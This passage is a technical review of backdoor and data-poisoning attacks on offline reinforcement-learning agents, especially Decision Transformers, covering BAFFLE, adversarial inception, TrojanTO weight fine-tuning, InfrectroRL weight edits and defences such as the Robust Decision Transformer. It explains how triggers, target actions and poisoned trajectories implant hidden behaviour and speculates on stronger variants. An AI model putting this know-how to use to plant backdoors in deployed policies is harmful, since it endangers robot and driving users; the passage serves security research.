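The averages include some agents that had hardly learned the task. On Carla-Lane, the best clean agent earned 440, but five of the nine poisoned agents earned less than 50 even without the trigger. The three that drove well (behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL) lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%, an average of about 27%. The overall average of 47.4% therefore overstates the danger to a competent driving agent. On Hopper, the overall average understates the danger because offline SAC earned so little that it had almost no reward to lose. The other eight agents lost an average of 71%.

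On the three robot tasks, 20 consecutive triggered steps lowered returns more than twice as much as 20 spread evenly over the episode, which lowered them by 28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9%. A robot can probably recover from one bad push, but not from a long series of them. Twenty steps is only a fiftieth of a robot episode, but about a tenth of a typical driving episode.

### Behaviour cloning, the closest relative

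Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions and ignores rewards. With the 20-step trigger, the behaviour-cloning agents lost 86.4% of their return on Hopper, 41.3% on HalfCheetah, 76.2% on Walker2d and 35.5% on Carla-Lane. Of the nine results, this one is the most informative about sequence models, because a sequence model is essentially behaviour cloning with a requested return and a memory of recent steps.

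Gong and colleagues describe behaviour cloning as "more vulnerable" than the other algorithms. It did lose the most on Hopper, but its average fall across the four tasks, 59.9%, was the fifth largest of the nine, behind PLAS-P (65.3%), AWAC, TD3+BC and BEAR. The Walker2d figure is also weak evidence about strong agents, because the poisoned clone earned only 835 there before the trigger appeared, less than a quarter of the best clean agent's return.

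Behaviour cloning never uses rewards, so the high rewards cannot have contributed to its backdoor. The edits to states and actions alone made the backdoor about as damaging as in algorithms that learn from reward. This is good evidence that a backdoor in an offline dataset can work without false rewards.

By this reasoning, a Decision Transformer trained on the same files should also acquire the backdoor. The attacker edits steps at random, so the bad actions occur in episodes at every level of return. The false rewards stay within the normal range, so they shift an episode's returns-to-go only moderately. If 100 of the 1,000 rewards in a Hopper episode rise from 3 to 4, for example, a return of 3,000 becomes 3,100. The bad actions therefore have nearly the same return labels as the good ones around them, and a user cannot avoid them by requesting a high return.

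The context window should not prevent this either. If one step in ten contains the trigger, a window of 20 steps contains two on average, surrounded by ordinary steps. The model's inputs at deployment would contain much the same mixture. This is an inference from how BAFFLE edits the data, and the available experiment on sequence models used a different version of the attack.

### BAFFLE on three sequence models

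Dai and colleagues had to give BAFFLE a fixed target action to compare it with their own action-level attack. They poisoned 10% of the trajectories by adding the trigger to the states, replacing the recorded actions with the target action, and changing the rewards. This version of BAFFLE no longer needs a weak policy to find bad actions.

The main comparison covers the Decision Transformer, the Graph Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer on six D4RL tasks, with three target actions. The mean attack success rate was 0.369, and the mean benign task performance was 0.792. The mean success rate was 0.430 for the Decision Transformer, 0.296 for the Graph Decision Transformer and 0.381 for the Decision ConvFormer.

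The Decision Transformer on Franka Kitchen was an exception, with an attack success rate of 0.946. The attack produced each of the three target actions in at least 88% of episodes. It also reduced the model's normal performance by about a third, which a careful user would probably notice. The attack success rates for the other two models on the same task were only 0.341 and 0.481, and it is unclear why the Decision Transformer was so much easier to attack.

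### Why the choice of target action matters so much

The mean success rate of 0.369 averages over three target actions with very different results. The mean was 0.862 when the target was the upper limit on every joint, 0.112 when it rose by 0.1 from one joint to the next, and about 0.13 when it was a fixed set of random values. The results differed most for the Graph Decision Transformer, where the attack succeeded in about 85% of episodes with the upper-limit target and about 2% with each of the other two.

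Dai and colleagues also ran BAFFLE with six target actions on two tasks, and got these attack success rates:

| Target action | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on every joint | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Lower limit on every joint | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Zero on every joint | 0.777 | 0.110 |
| Rising by 0.1 from joint to joint | 0.507 | 0.413 |
| Fixed random values | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Alternating between 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.160 | 0.253 |

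They report similar figures for Hopper, but used their own attack there instead of BAFFLE.

A likely reason for the pattern is how these networks produce actions. Implementations commonly pass each output through a function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An internal value of 3 becomes 0.995 and a value of 6 becomes almost exactly 1, so training can reach the upper limit just by pushing the internal value up far enough, and overshooting does no harm. A target of 0.3 needs an internal value close to 0.31, and an error in either direction can cause a miss. The model also has to get every joint right at once. This explanation fits the table, but nobody has tested it directly.

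One of the targets in the main comparison may have been impossible to reach in the Pen task, where an action has 24 components. If the target starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each component, its twelfth component is 1.1, which is above the upper limit of the action range. All three attacks scored exactly zero with this target on Pen, on all three models. Excluding these results would raise BAFFLE's overall mean only slightly, from 0.369 to 0.391, but they don't measure a model's resistance.

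### Inconsistent figures

Some of the published numbers are also doubtful. In the detailed results, the Decision Transformer with the upper-limit target has attack success rates of 0.986, 0.930 and 0.983 on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and benign performance of 0.623, 0.093 and 0.000. The same six numbers appear in a separate test of how much data an attacker must poison, but with the two measures swapped.

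The separate test looks more plausible, because its attack success generally rises and its benign performance falls as the share of poisoned data grows. If it is right, the overall success rate drops from 0.369 to about 0.33, and the rate for the upper-limit target drops from 0.862 to about 0.74. The combined scores do not change, because swapping the two measures does not affect their harmonic mean.

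Yet the table above shows almost perfect success on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with the same target and the same share of poisoned trajectories. The trigger was apparently in different sensor readings, which can make a large difference. Oddly, BAFFLE and the rival attack IMC also have identical results to three decimals on all three locomotion tasks for the Decision ConvFormer with the upper-limit target. The Graph Decision Transformer's figures have neither problem, so they are the safest evidence that targets at the edge of the range are much easier to implant.

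### Is BAFFLE "largely ineffective" on sequence models?

Dai and colleagues claim that existing backdoor attacks are "largely ineffective". This fairly describes BAFFLE's results when the attacker wants one exact action from the interior of the action range, but not its results for extreme actions, which may well be the ones an attacker wants on a robot.

The claim also relies on a success rate that doesn't match the attack's purpose. Gong and colleagues built BAFFLE to lower the return, and any sufficiently bad action does that. The success rate used here counts an attack as failed if the model misses the target action slightly on one joint, even if the robot falls over.

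In one experiment, Dai and colleagues measured the return under repeated triggers. The model poisoned with BAFFLE earned 0.751 of the clean return without the trigger. This fell to 0.619 when the trigger appeared every 50 steps, 0.479 when it appeared every 10 steps, and 0.484 when it appeared for 20 steps in a row. The last figure is 36% below the return without the trigger, compared with losses of 54% to 65% for the older algorithms on the robot tasks. The comparison is rough, because the scales differ and the task is not named in the results. Dai and colleagues call BAFFLE's impact moderate, while their own attack drove the return almost to zero. If they also used a fixed target action here, the test probably understates what BAFFLE can do with bad actions chosen for each state.

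It is also unclear whether sequence modelling causes the low success rates. Dai and colleagues did not run their version of BAFFLE on a value-based agent with the same exact-action test, so CQL or TD3+BC might miss interior targets just as often. The usual explanation, that sequence models do not maximise reward, fits badly with the behaviour-cloning result, in which a learner that ignores reward lost more than half its return.

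The poisoning method may be a better explanation. If the attacker adds the trigger to every state of a trajectory and writes the target action into every step, each window contains 20 triggered states and a series of identical past actions. A sequence model can reduce its training error on these windows by repeating the previous action, without learning much about the trigger. At deployment, the trigger appears at a single step after a run of ordinary states and actions, so repeating the previous action no longer produces the target action.

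Dai and colleagues account for this mismatch in their own attack by triggering only one step in each poisoned segment. When they triggered every state instead, the attack's success rate dropped by about a quarter. The original BAFFLE edits scattered steps, so it avoids most of the problem. A fair test would train a Decision Transformer, a behaviour-cloning agent and a value-based agent on the original poisoned files and compare how much each agent's return falls.

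### Replacing the actions that earned high returns

Conference reviewers criticised BAFFLE for editing randomly chosen steps. Gong and colleagues replied that choosing steps more selectively could leave a pattern that reveals the attack. A newer method chooses steps selectively because it has to work without extreme rewards.

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun and colleagues start from a simple environment in which earlier attacks fail. From the starting state, the ordinary action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 with a discount of 0.9. The target action ends the episode with no reward. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who edits rewards can raise the target action's value only to 1, so the agent still prefers the ordinary action.

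TrojDRL's strong attacker forces the agent to take the target action during training, but this does not solve the problem. The agent tries the action more often, yet the episode still ends each time, and the action is still worth only 1.

Adversarial inception changes the record of an episode after it ends. The attacker lets the agent take the ordinary action and collect its rewards, then adds the trigger to the starting state in the stored copy and replaces the ordinary action with the target action. The learner trains on a record in which the target action led to all the later rewards, so it values that action at 9 or more. A reward of 1 on that step would raise the value to 10 and make the target action the better choice. That reward is within the normal range, so clipping would not stop the attack in this environment.

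The attacker has to know which actions lead to high returns, and estimates this with a method based on deep Q-learning. Rathbun and colleagues evaluated the attack on Atari games, network defence, simplified driving and a navigation task with safety constraints. In the Atari game Q*bert, where real rewards lie between 0 and 1, they found that earlier attacks used false rewards ranging from −5 to +6.

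Adversarial inception targets agents that learn online and choose from a fixed list of actions. Its central trick should also work well on sequence models, though this is an untested inference. The edited record contains a triggered state, the target action and a high return-to-go, and a return-conditioned model imitates such records when the user requests a high return.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes reach the return that a user will request. An attacker who edits steps in those 100 episodes links the target action to that return in the training data. Editing the other 900 would matter less, because they correspond to lower requested returns. Choosing steps at random would put most of the edits in those 900. The attack would also be easier to carry out on a fixed dataset, because the episodes are already finished and the attacker needs no access to the training process.

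A step with a high estimated value can occur in an episode with a mediocre total return, so selecting steps by value would not always pick the right ones for a sequence model. In data such as medium-expert, where whole episodes are either good or mediocre, selecting by value and selecting by episode return should mostly agree. With continuous actions, the attacker would also have the same difficulty with interior targets as BAFFLE. The attack would probably work best on models with discrete actions, such as a Decision Transformer that plays Atari games.

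Editing the action leaves a mismatch that a defender could look for, because the recorded next state still follows from the original action. A defender who can predict the next state well from the state and action should be able to spot the edited steps. The same check could find BAFFLE's edits, because that attack also appears to leave the next state unchanged. It would work less well where the original and replacement actions have nearly the same immediate effect.

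### Data from a tampered simulator

The reward-free attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* could reach a sequence model only through its training data, because the model never acts in the tampered simulator while it learns. The attack's outcome would therefore depend on who collected the data.

Many datasets, such as D4RL's medium datasets, come from agents that other researchers trained in a simulator. If such an agent picked up a backdoor during training, and the trigger appears in the recorded episodes, the data will contain the target action in triggered states. A sequence model would copy this behaviour, and so would plain behaviour cloning.

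The training data may also come from an agent that never learned the backdoor, such as a human operator or a fixed controller. Suppose this agent visits a triggered state once in each of 100 episodes and takes the target action in only five of them. The attacker has changed the simulator so that 80% of the episodes with the target action end with a high return, compared with only 2% of the others. The target action then accounts for 4 of the roughly 5.9 expected high-return episodes. An ideal return-conditioned model would take it about 68% of the time when the user requests a high return, while a behaviour-cloned model would take it 5% of the time.

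These invented numbers show how return conditioning could amplify a backdoor that simple imitation would almost ignore. The amplification requires that the data contain at least a few records of the target action and that the simulator's changes affect the return of the whole episode. A brief setback that the agent can recover from would hardly change which episodes the model imitates.

Checking each recorded step against the simulator would not expose this attack, because the agent took the recorded actions and the simulator produced the next states and rewards. A defender would have to compare the data with the real environment or with an independent simulator.

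## Implanting a backdoor in a model that is already trained

An attacker who can change the weights of a trained model can implant a backdoor without touching its training data. TrojanTO, which Dai and colleagues released in June 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, works this way. In their tests it implants exact actions far more reliably than BAFFLE, but its success varies widely between tasks and target actions. Very little of the method depends on the requested return. Researchers have also implanted backdoors in trained policy-gradient agents, in one case without using any data.

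### What the attacker has and wants

An attacker could take a policy from a public site such as Hugging Face, fine-tune it (train it further on a little data) and upload the result for others to use. An employee with access to a company's models could do the same. The attack needs only about ten trajectories, or recorded episodes. Dai and colleagues point out that these are easy to get without raising suspicion, because people routinely run a model for a few episodes to check that it loaded correctly.

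The attacker must also alter an observation at deployment, which is probably the hardest condition to meet on a real robot. The trigger in these experiments shifts three numbers in the state, such as a joint's angle or speed, and an attacker can't do that by placing an object in front of a camera. Dai and colleagues leave image-based triggers, which would be more physically plausible, to future work.

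The attacker's objective has two parts. With the history and the returns-to-go left out, it is to minimise

Σ ‖π̃(s + δ) − a⁺‖ + λ ‖π̃(s) − π(s)‖

where π is the original model, π̃ the altered one, δ the trigger and a⁺ the target action. The first part pulls the output towards the target action whenever the latest state contains the trigger. The second keeps the output close to the original model's in every other case, and λ sets how much that counts.

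In the actual fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues replace the second part with the usual imitation loss on the attacker's trajectories. This trains the altered model to match the actions recorded in about ten episodes rather than its own earlier behaviour. Its behaviour may therefore drift in situations those episodes do not cover, so the attacker's choice of episodes matters.

### How the attack works

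The first of TrojanTO's three components, trajectory filtering, discards short episodes before fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues assume that long episodes are more likely to show successful behaviour, and that a model fine-tuned on a few failures would learn to fail.

The second component, called batch poisoning, keeps the training examples similar to what the model will see during the attack. The attacker copies each batch of training segments and leaves one copy intact. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger at one randomly chosen step and trains the model to output the target action there. The trigger then appears after a run of ordinary states and actions, as it will at deployment.

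Alternating training adjusts the trigger and the weights in turn. The attacker first holds the weights fixed and changes the trigger's values to move the model's output closer to the target action, then holds the trigger fixed and trains the weights on both parts of the objective. A trigger that already pushes the output towards the target action needs a smaller change to the weights, which should do less damage to normal behaviour. In the second half of the attack, only the weights change.

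The alternation comes from input model co-optimization (IMC), which *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) introduced for classifiers, such as networks that label images. An attacker can force an error by changing either the input or the model. Large changes to the input are easy to notice, and large changes to the model affect inputs that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Pang and colleagues found that small changes to both achieve much more together than either does alone. IMC has no components for handling rewards, returns or sequences of decisions. Dai and colleagues use it as a baseline, so the comparison roughly shows how much TrojanTO gains from the components designed for sequence models.

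### Results on six tasks

Dai and colleagues ran TrojanTO on the same three models, six D4RL tasks and three target actions as BAFFLE, with three training runs each. Its mean scores were 0.719 for attack success rate, 0.914 for benign task performance and 0.701 combined. IMC, a method built for classifiers, had a combined score of 0.551, or 79% of TrojanTO's.

The means hide a wide spread. Each cell below gives attack success first and benign performance second:

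| Task | Decision Transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.362 / 0.882 | 0.508 / 0.766 | 0.931 / 0.854 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.000 / 0.982 | 0.967 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Walker2d | 0.990 / 0.926 | 0.418 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.982 |
| AntMaze | 0.296 / 0.843 | 0.334 / 0.963 | 0.572 / 0.884 |
| Franka Kitchen | 0.969 / 0.455 | 0.889 / 0.887 | 0.960 / 0.982 |
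| Pen | 0.661 / 1.000 | 0.667 / 0.976 | 0.428 / 0.984 |

Most of the low success rates come from target actions inside the action range. The mean success rate was 0.979 when the target was the upper limit on every joint, 0.550 when it rose by 0.1 from joint to joint, and about 0.63 for the fixed random values. On Hopper, the attack on the Decision Transformer succeeded in every episode with the upper-limit target, but in only 2% and 7% of episodes with the other two targets. On AntMaze, the random target almost never worked on any of the three models.

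The Pen results look weaker than they are because one of the three targets probably lies outside the action range, as with BAFFLE. If so, no attack could average more than 0.667 on Pen, and TrojanTO reaches or nearly reaches that limit on two models. Excluding the impossible cases raises TrojanTO's overall success rate to about 0.76 and IMC's from 0.575 to about 0.61.

More joints do not necessarily make the attack harder. Interior targets mostly failed on Hopper, whose actions have three components, but nearly always worked on HalfCheetah, whose actions have six.

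On Franka Kitchen, the attack cut the Decision Transformer's normal return by more than half with every target action. A user who knew the model's published score would notice this. But the clean model scored 1.39, so the damaged one still scored roughly 0.63, more than the clean Graph Decision Transformer (0.58) or Decision ConvFormer (0.46). That might look acceptable to someone who had no reference score.

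TrojanTO had a higher combined score than IMC in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task. IMC scored higher in the other five, with clear leads for the Decision ConvFormer on AntMaze (0.752 against 0.559) and Pen (0.655 against 0.477). In three cases, IMC's published figures duplicate BAFFLE's. Even if IMC's true scores in those cases were perfect, its mean would rise only to about 0.565.

### What each component contributes

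Dai and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the whole experiment:

| Version | Attack success | Benign performance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.701 |
| No trajectory filtering | 0.678 | 0.850 | 0.657 |
| Trigger on every state | 0.528 | 0.836 | 0.517 |
| No alternation | 0.507 | 0.911 | 0.517 |

Their summary by architecture appears to swap the labels of the Graph Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer. Its figures for the complete attack match the main results only if the two labels are switched, and the detailed results confirm this. The figures below use the corrected labels.

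When the attacker triggered every state instead of poisoning a single step, the success rate fell from 0.631 to 0.312 on the Graph Decision Transformer and from 0.814 to 0.571 on the Decision ConvFormer. On the Decision Transformer it barely changed, from 0.713 to 0.701. This weakens the explanation that BAFFLE did poorly on sequence models because they learned to repeat the previous action, since that should have affected the Decision Transformer as well.

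The attacker also needs a separate loss term for the poisoned step. If the step's error is only averaged over a window of 20 steps, it counts for just a twentieth of the loss. On the three locomotion tasks, adding the separate term raised the success rate from 0.474 to 0.667 and lowered benign performance slightly, from 0.938 to 0.916.

Trajectory filtering helps on average but hurts on some tasks. Without it, the success rate on AntMaze rose for all three models, for example from 0.334 to 0.751 for the Graph Decision Transformer, although benign performance fell. On Franka Kitchen, the Decision Transformer kept 0.850 of its normal return without filtering and 0.455 with it. The likely cause is that filtering assumes long episodes are good ones. Length is a fair sign of success in Hopper, where an episode ends early if the robot falls, but a long episode in a maze may just mean that the robot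 wandered.

A further test with the upper-limit target fits this explanation. On Hopper, the combined score was 0.130 when the attacker kept only the shortest episodes, 0.344 with random episodes and 0.670 with filtering. On HalfCheetah, a fall does not end the episode, so episode length carries no information. The three scores there differed by at most 0.003.

The attack works best when the attacker alternates between updating the trigger and updating the weights at an intermediate frequency. On the locomotion tasks, the success rate was 0.80 at that frequency, compared with 0.59 without alternation and 0.53 when the attacker switched thousands of times. With that many switches, the trigger probably changes too often for the model to learn it.

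### Sensitivity to the trigger's position and to noise

Whether the attack works can depend on which sensor readings carry the trigger. Dai and colleagues tried five sets of three readings with the rising target action, and the success rate ranged from 0.000 to 0.915 on HalfCheetah and from 0.013 to 0.880 on Walker2d. A larger trigger is not necessarily stronger, since putting the trigger in every reading gave a success rate of zero on both tasks.

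The later experiments used the best set, so the results on HalfCheetah and Walker2d are somewhat optimistic, because the attacker had already seen which position worked on those two tasks. The position was not chosen for Hopper and AntMaze, which may partly explain why they look much harder. An attacker who can test the altered model before releasing it could repeat this search for each task, although it would take more time.

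No reliable shortcut for the search is known. On Walker2d, Dai and colleagues measured how strongly the model's output depends on each sensor reading, then placed triggers in the three most influential readings and in the three least influential. Both choices worked less well than random positions. Checking only the most influential sensors would therefore not be a safe way for a defender to look for triggers.

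The trigger's values also matter, but optimising them does not always beat choosing them by hand. With the choice of readings fixed, an optimised trigger succeeded in 55.7% of episodes on HalfCheetah, where four other ways of choosing the values never succeeded. On Walker2d, values chosen by hand succeeded in 61.7% of episodes, against 36.7% for the optimised trigger.

The implanted backdoor tolerates some noise in the trigger. Dai and colleagues multiplied each component of the trigger by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The success rate stayed at 1.000 on HalfCheetah but fell from 0.895 to 0.870 on Hopper and from 0.980 to 0.777 on Walker2d. The test used the upper-limit target, where an output that overshoots still counts as a hit, so the results are weak evidence about interior targets. If many inputs near the trigger activate the backdoor, though, a user or defender is more likely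 to come across one.

### How long one trigger lasts

Because a triggered state stays in the 20-step context window, Dai and colleagues could build a persistent backdoor, in which one trigger produces the target action at the following steps too. The table gives the combined score with the upper-limit target:

| Further steps with the target action | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
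| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

Extending the effect to 15 steps therefore has little downside. It makes the attack more practical, because the attacker can cause a long run of bad actions by tampering with only one observation. This would not work on an agent that acts only on the current state, unless the trigger changed the state in a lasting way.

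Dai and colleagues describe the window as a fundamental limit, because the trigger eventually drops out of the input. But the backdoor might outlast the trigger, because the window also contains the model's own past actions. A run of target actions remains visible after the trigger has gone, and a model could in principle learn to continue it. Whether this happens is not known, since the longest test stopped at 15 steps.

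In the ordinary version of the attack, the attacker trains the model on windows without a trigger and on the one step where the trigger appears, but not on the next 19 steps, when the old trigger is still in the window. The model's behaviour in those steps could be almost anything, including harmful actions that the attacker did not choose.

This may contribute to the large losses under repeated triggers. In one experiment, a model poisoned with TrojanTO earned 0.866 of the clean return without a trigger. This fell to 0.398 when the trigger appeared every 50 steps and to 0.162 when it appeared every 10. At the higher rate, the model's window of 20 almost always contains a trigger. Five triggers in a row lowered the return only to 0.766, but ten in a row lowered it to 0.018. The experiment does not separate the harm done by the forced actions from the harm done by old triggers in the window.

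### What the 0.3% budget means

The abstract on the ICLR page for TrojanTO gives the attack budget as 0.3% of trajectories. This is ten trajectories divided by 3,318, the average number of trajectories in the six datasets. The AntMaze dataset raises that average because it has 10,153 trajectories. Ten trajectories are 0.1% of the AntMaze dataset but 1.7% of the Franka Kitchen dataset, which has 600. Averaging the six percentages would give about 0.7%.

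The more serious problem with the 0.3% figure is that the attacker doesn't change the original dataset or even need access to it. The same ten trajectories would be just as useful against a model trained on a million trajectories, but the percentage would be far smaller.

TrojanTO's attacker needs very little data because write access to the weights gives full control over the fine-tuning, including the loss and the number of updates. BAFFLE's attacker cannot control the training, so comparing TrojanTO's data requirement with BAFFLE's 10% is misleading. Which attack is easier depends on whether a victim is more likely to download a dataset or a finished model.

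More data would not help this attacker much. On Hopper, with the Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer, Dai and colleagues increased the attacker's data from 10 trajectories to 1,000. The mean success rate stayed between 0.61 and 0.68, while benign performance rose from 0.87 to 1.00. Extra trajectories seem to help the model keep its normal behaviour, but they do not make interior targets easier to hit.

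Dai and colleagues gave the attacker a slight advantage by drawing the ten trajectories from the original training data, as a stand-in for episodes that an attacker would collect by running the model. Collected episodes might work equally well, but nobody has tested this.

### Backdoors in trained agents of other kinds

Little of TrojanTO depends on return conditioning. The attack leaves the returns-to-go unchanged, a choice Dai and colleagues base on their reward experiment. Alternation works on any network the attacker can compute gradients through, and filtering could help whenever someone fine-tunes a policy by imitation. Poisoning a single step solves a problem that only models with a history have, because an agent that sees one state at a time has no window to fill with triggers. Persistence also needs a history, but it should be just as possible in a model that has a history and no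 return input.

The return a user requests could still affect the attack. The poisoned steps keep the returns-to-go of the attacker's trajectories, so the model learns the backdoor together with those values, and requesting a very different return might weaken it. Measuring the attack's success rate at different target returns would be a simple test, but Dai and colleagues do not report this.

Agents trained on reward appear harder to attack after training. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) continued training already trained agents with four reward-based attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets. On three simulated robot tasks, the mean attack success rate was 0.178 and benign performance was 0.745. They argue that a trained network's weights are already fitted to the normal task and that the network has lost some of its ability to learn. The backdoor needs weights that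 the normal task already uses, whereas a new network can learn both behaviours together.

This resistance depends on the training method. When Ma and colleagues added sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions that still work well after small weight changes, the backdoor's success rose to 0.326 and benign performance to 0.814. The best combination of techniques gave 0.418 and 0.915. The techniques are commonly used to keep an agent able to learn, and most of the others reduced the backdoor's success when used alone.

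The gap between 0.178 and TrojanTO's 0.719 is not good evidence that reward-trained agents are safer. The tasks, networks and target actions differ. More importantly, the four attacks teach the backdoor through rewards, so the agent has to try the target action and learn that it is rewarded. A policy network maps states to actions however it was trained, so an attacker who has the weights can skip this step and train the network directly to output the target action, as TrojanTO does with a sequence model.

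Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, describe InfrectroRL, an attack that requires no training. It edits a few weights of an agent already trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method that SleeperNets also targeted. The edits link one neuron in each layer into a chain that responds only to the trigger and amplifies the signal from layer to layer, until the target action outweighs all others. The attack needs no trajectories and only minutes of computing time.

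On six Atari games, the edited agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they kept all of their normal score on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, 94% on Beam Rider, 87% on Seaquest and 85% on Q*bert. Vyas and colleagues prove that on ordinary inputs the edited network performs like the original with the converted neurons removed, so the loss in score depends on how much those neurons mattered.

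These success rates are not directly comparable with TrojanTO's either. In an Atari game, the attacker only needs to make one action score higher than a few others, while TrojanTO has to produce a precise value for every joint. Vyas and colleagues expect their method to extend to other policy networks, but they tested it only on games with discrete actions. It probably would not work unchanged on a Decision Transformer, because attention and the layers that rescale signals would interfere with a simple chain of neurons.

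A Q-learning agent has no separate policy network, so the attacker would have to change its value estimates until the target action had the highest value whenever the trigger was present. Ordinary fine-tuning should be able to do this, though this is an inference from how such agents choose actions.

Dai and colleagues ran TrojanTO only on sequence models. A direct test of what the attack depends on would run it on several kinds of agent with the same task, trajectories and target actions. Including the two-layer return-conditioned network from *RvS* would show whether the attack requires attention or a history, and including the policy network of TD3+BC would show whether it requires a return input. The evidence so far suggests that the main vulnerability is write access to the weights, which would put almost any neural policy at risk.

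## General corruption of the training data

Errors in training data can harm an agent even without a backdoor trigger. Sensors fail, people mislabel records, and some attackers only want the agent to perform badly. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the Decision Transformer often copes with such errors better than value-based methods do, and they built a hardened version, the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT). (They are a different group from Xu, Gumaste and Singh, who designed the reward-poisoning attack.) The advantage of sequence models is clearest on small datasets and with corrupted states. It partly disappears on large datasets, and it is no reason to expect these models to resist backdoors.

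### Noise in 30% of the data

The first experiment uses the medium-replay datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Xu and colleagues corrupt 30% of the states, actions or rewards. They add uniform random noise of up to one standard deviation to each component of a corrupted state or action. They replace each corrupted reward with a random number between −30 and 30, because smaller reward noise did little harm to offline methods. They repeat the experiment with a random 10% of the episodes.

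The comparison includes behaviour cloning and three temporal-difference methods, which update each value estimate using the estimate for the next state, as Q-learning does. These are CQL; UWMSG, which gives less weight to steps on which several Q-networks disagree; and RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data. The table gives mean scores over the three tasks:

| Corrupted element | Data used | Behaviour cloning | CQL | UWMSG | RIQL | Decision Transformer |
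|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | all | 26.2 | 30.6 | 8.2 | 22.7 | 42.1 |
| States | 10% | 8.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 20.1 |
| Actions | all | 25.0 | 25.2 | 47.4 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
| Actions | 10% | 8.1 | 8.2 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| Rewards | all | 28.7 | 37.2 | 51.3 | 60.4 | 52.3 |
| Rewards | 10% | 10.6 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 24.2 |

With 10% of the data, the Decision Transformer has the highest score for every type of corruption. With all the data, it leads by a wide margin when states are corrupted, but RIQL does better when actions or rewards are corrupted. RIQL's lead in those two cases may be larger than measured, since Xu and colleagues note that it may have needed longer training on the full datasets.

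These scores depend both on how much the corruption hurts a method and on how well the method learns without corruption. Behaviour cloning makes it possible to separate the two because it ignores rewards, so its score with corrupted rewards is also its score on clean data. On the full datasets, corrupted states lower that score by only 9% and corrupted actions by 13%. On the 10% datasets, the losses are 19% and 24%. Broad noise therefore does rather little harm to plain imitation, and behaviour cloning scores low mostly because it copies good and bad episodes alike.

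### Why corrupted states hurt a Q-learner more

A corrupted state appears twice in the data of a temporal-difference method, once as the state of its own step and once as the next state of the step before. If 30% of the states are corrupted, about 51% of the steps contain at least one corrupted state. An error in the next state matters most because it distorts the target value used in training, and the distortion then spreads to earlier states, as it does with a false reward. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, a 2026 paper, also links the accumulation of errors in value-based methods to learning from their own estimates.

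A Decision Transformer uses a corrupt state only as an input. The recorded action that the model learns to predict is still correct, and a 20-step window contains about 14 clean states that can help predict it.

Adding rewards into a return also cancels much of the reward noise. Suppose one 1,000-step episode earns 3 per step and another earns 1. If random numbers replace 300 of the rewards in each, the recorded returns are about 2,100 and 700, give or take 300. The better episode still has the higher return almost every time, so conditioning on a high return still selects good behaviour. A Q-learner uses each reward separately, and a false reward can be ten times as large as a real one. These errors average out if the data contain many similar steps, which would explain why RIQL handles corrupted rewards well on the full datasets but less well with a tenth of the data.

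### The three techniques in the Robust Decision Transformer

RDT predicts the reward of each step as well as the action. This change alone improved performance when states or actions were corrupted, but reduced it when rewards were corrupted. Xu and colleagues then add three techniques from supervised learning.

**Embedding dropout** deals with corrupt inputs. The network first converts each return-to-go, state and action into an embedding, a longer list of numbers. During training, RDT sets a random selection of these numbers to zero:

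h̃ = m ⊙ h

Here h is the embedding, m is a random list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. Setting random elements of the embedding to zero keeps the model from relying too heavily on any single feature, which may be wrong. In a Walker2d test with corrupt states, this method worked better than dropping whole states, as an earlier variant called DeFog does, or single sensor readings. RDT drops 10% or 20% of the elements, and dropping half or more can lower performance.

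**Gaussian weighting** deals with corrupt labels. The loss becomes

L = mean of [ wₐ ‖â − a‖² + wᵣ ‖r̂ − r‖² ], with w = exp(−β δ²)

where â and r̂ are the predicted action and reward, δ is the current prediction error for the label in question, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a label with an error of 0.1 keeps 99% of its weight, one with an error of 1 keeps 37%, and one with an error of 2 keeps 2%. The method assumes that corrupt labels are harder to predict, and the training curves on Walker2d support this. A correct but unusual action is also hard to predict, however, so the weighting could suppress rare skills.

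The program treats w as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by making a large error even larger, because δ² exp(−β δ²) shrinks towards zero as δ grows.

**Iterative data correction** overwrites suspicious labels. RDT keeps track of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its prediction errors, and computes

z = (δ − μ) / σ

for each label. If z exceeds ζσ, with ζ around 5, the model's own prediction permanently replaces the label in the dataset. After correcting a reward, RDT also recalculates the returns-to-go.

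The extra σ in this rule may be essential, although it looks like a slip. In any set of numbers, at most 1 in 26 can lie five or more standard deviations above the mean, so the usual rule, z > 5, could flag less than 4% of the labels at a time, even though 30% are corrupt. Multiplying the threshold by σ lowers it whenever σ is below 1.

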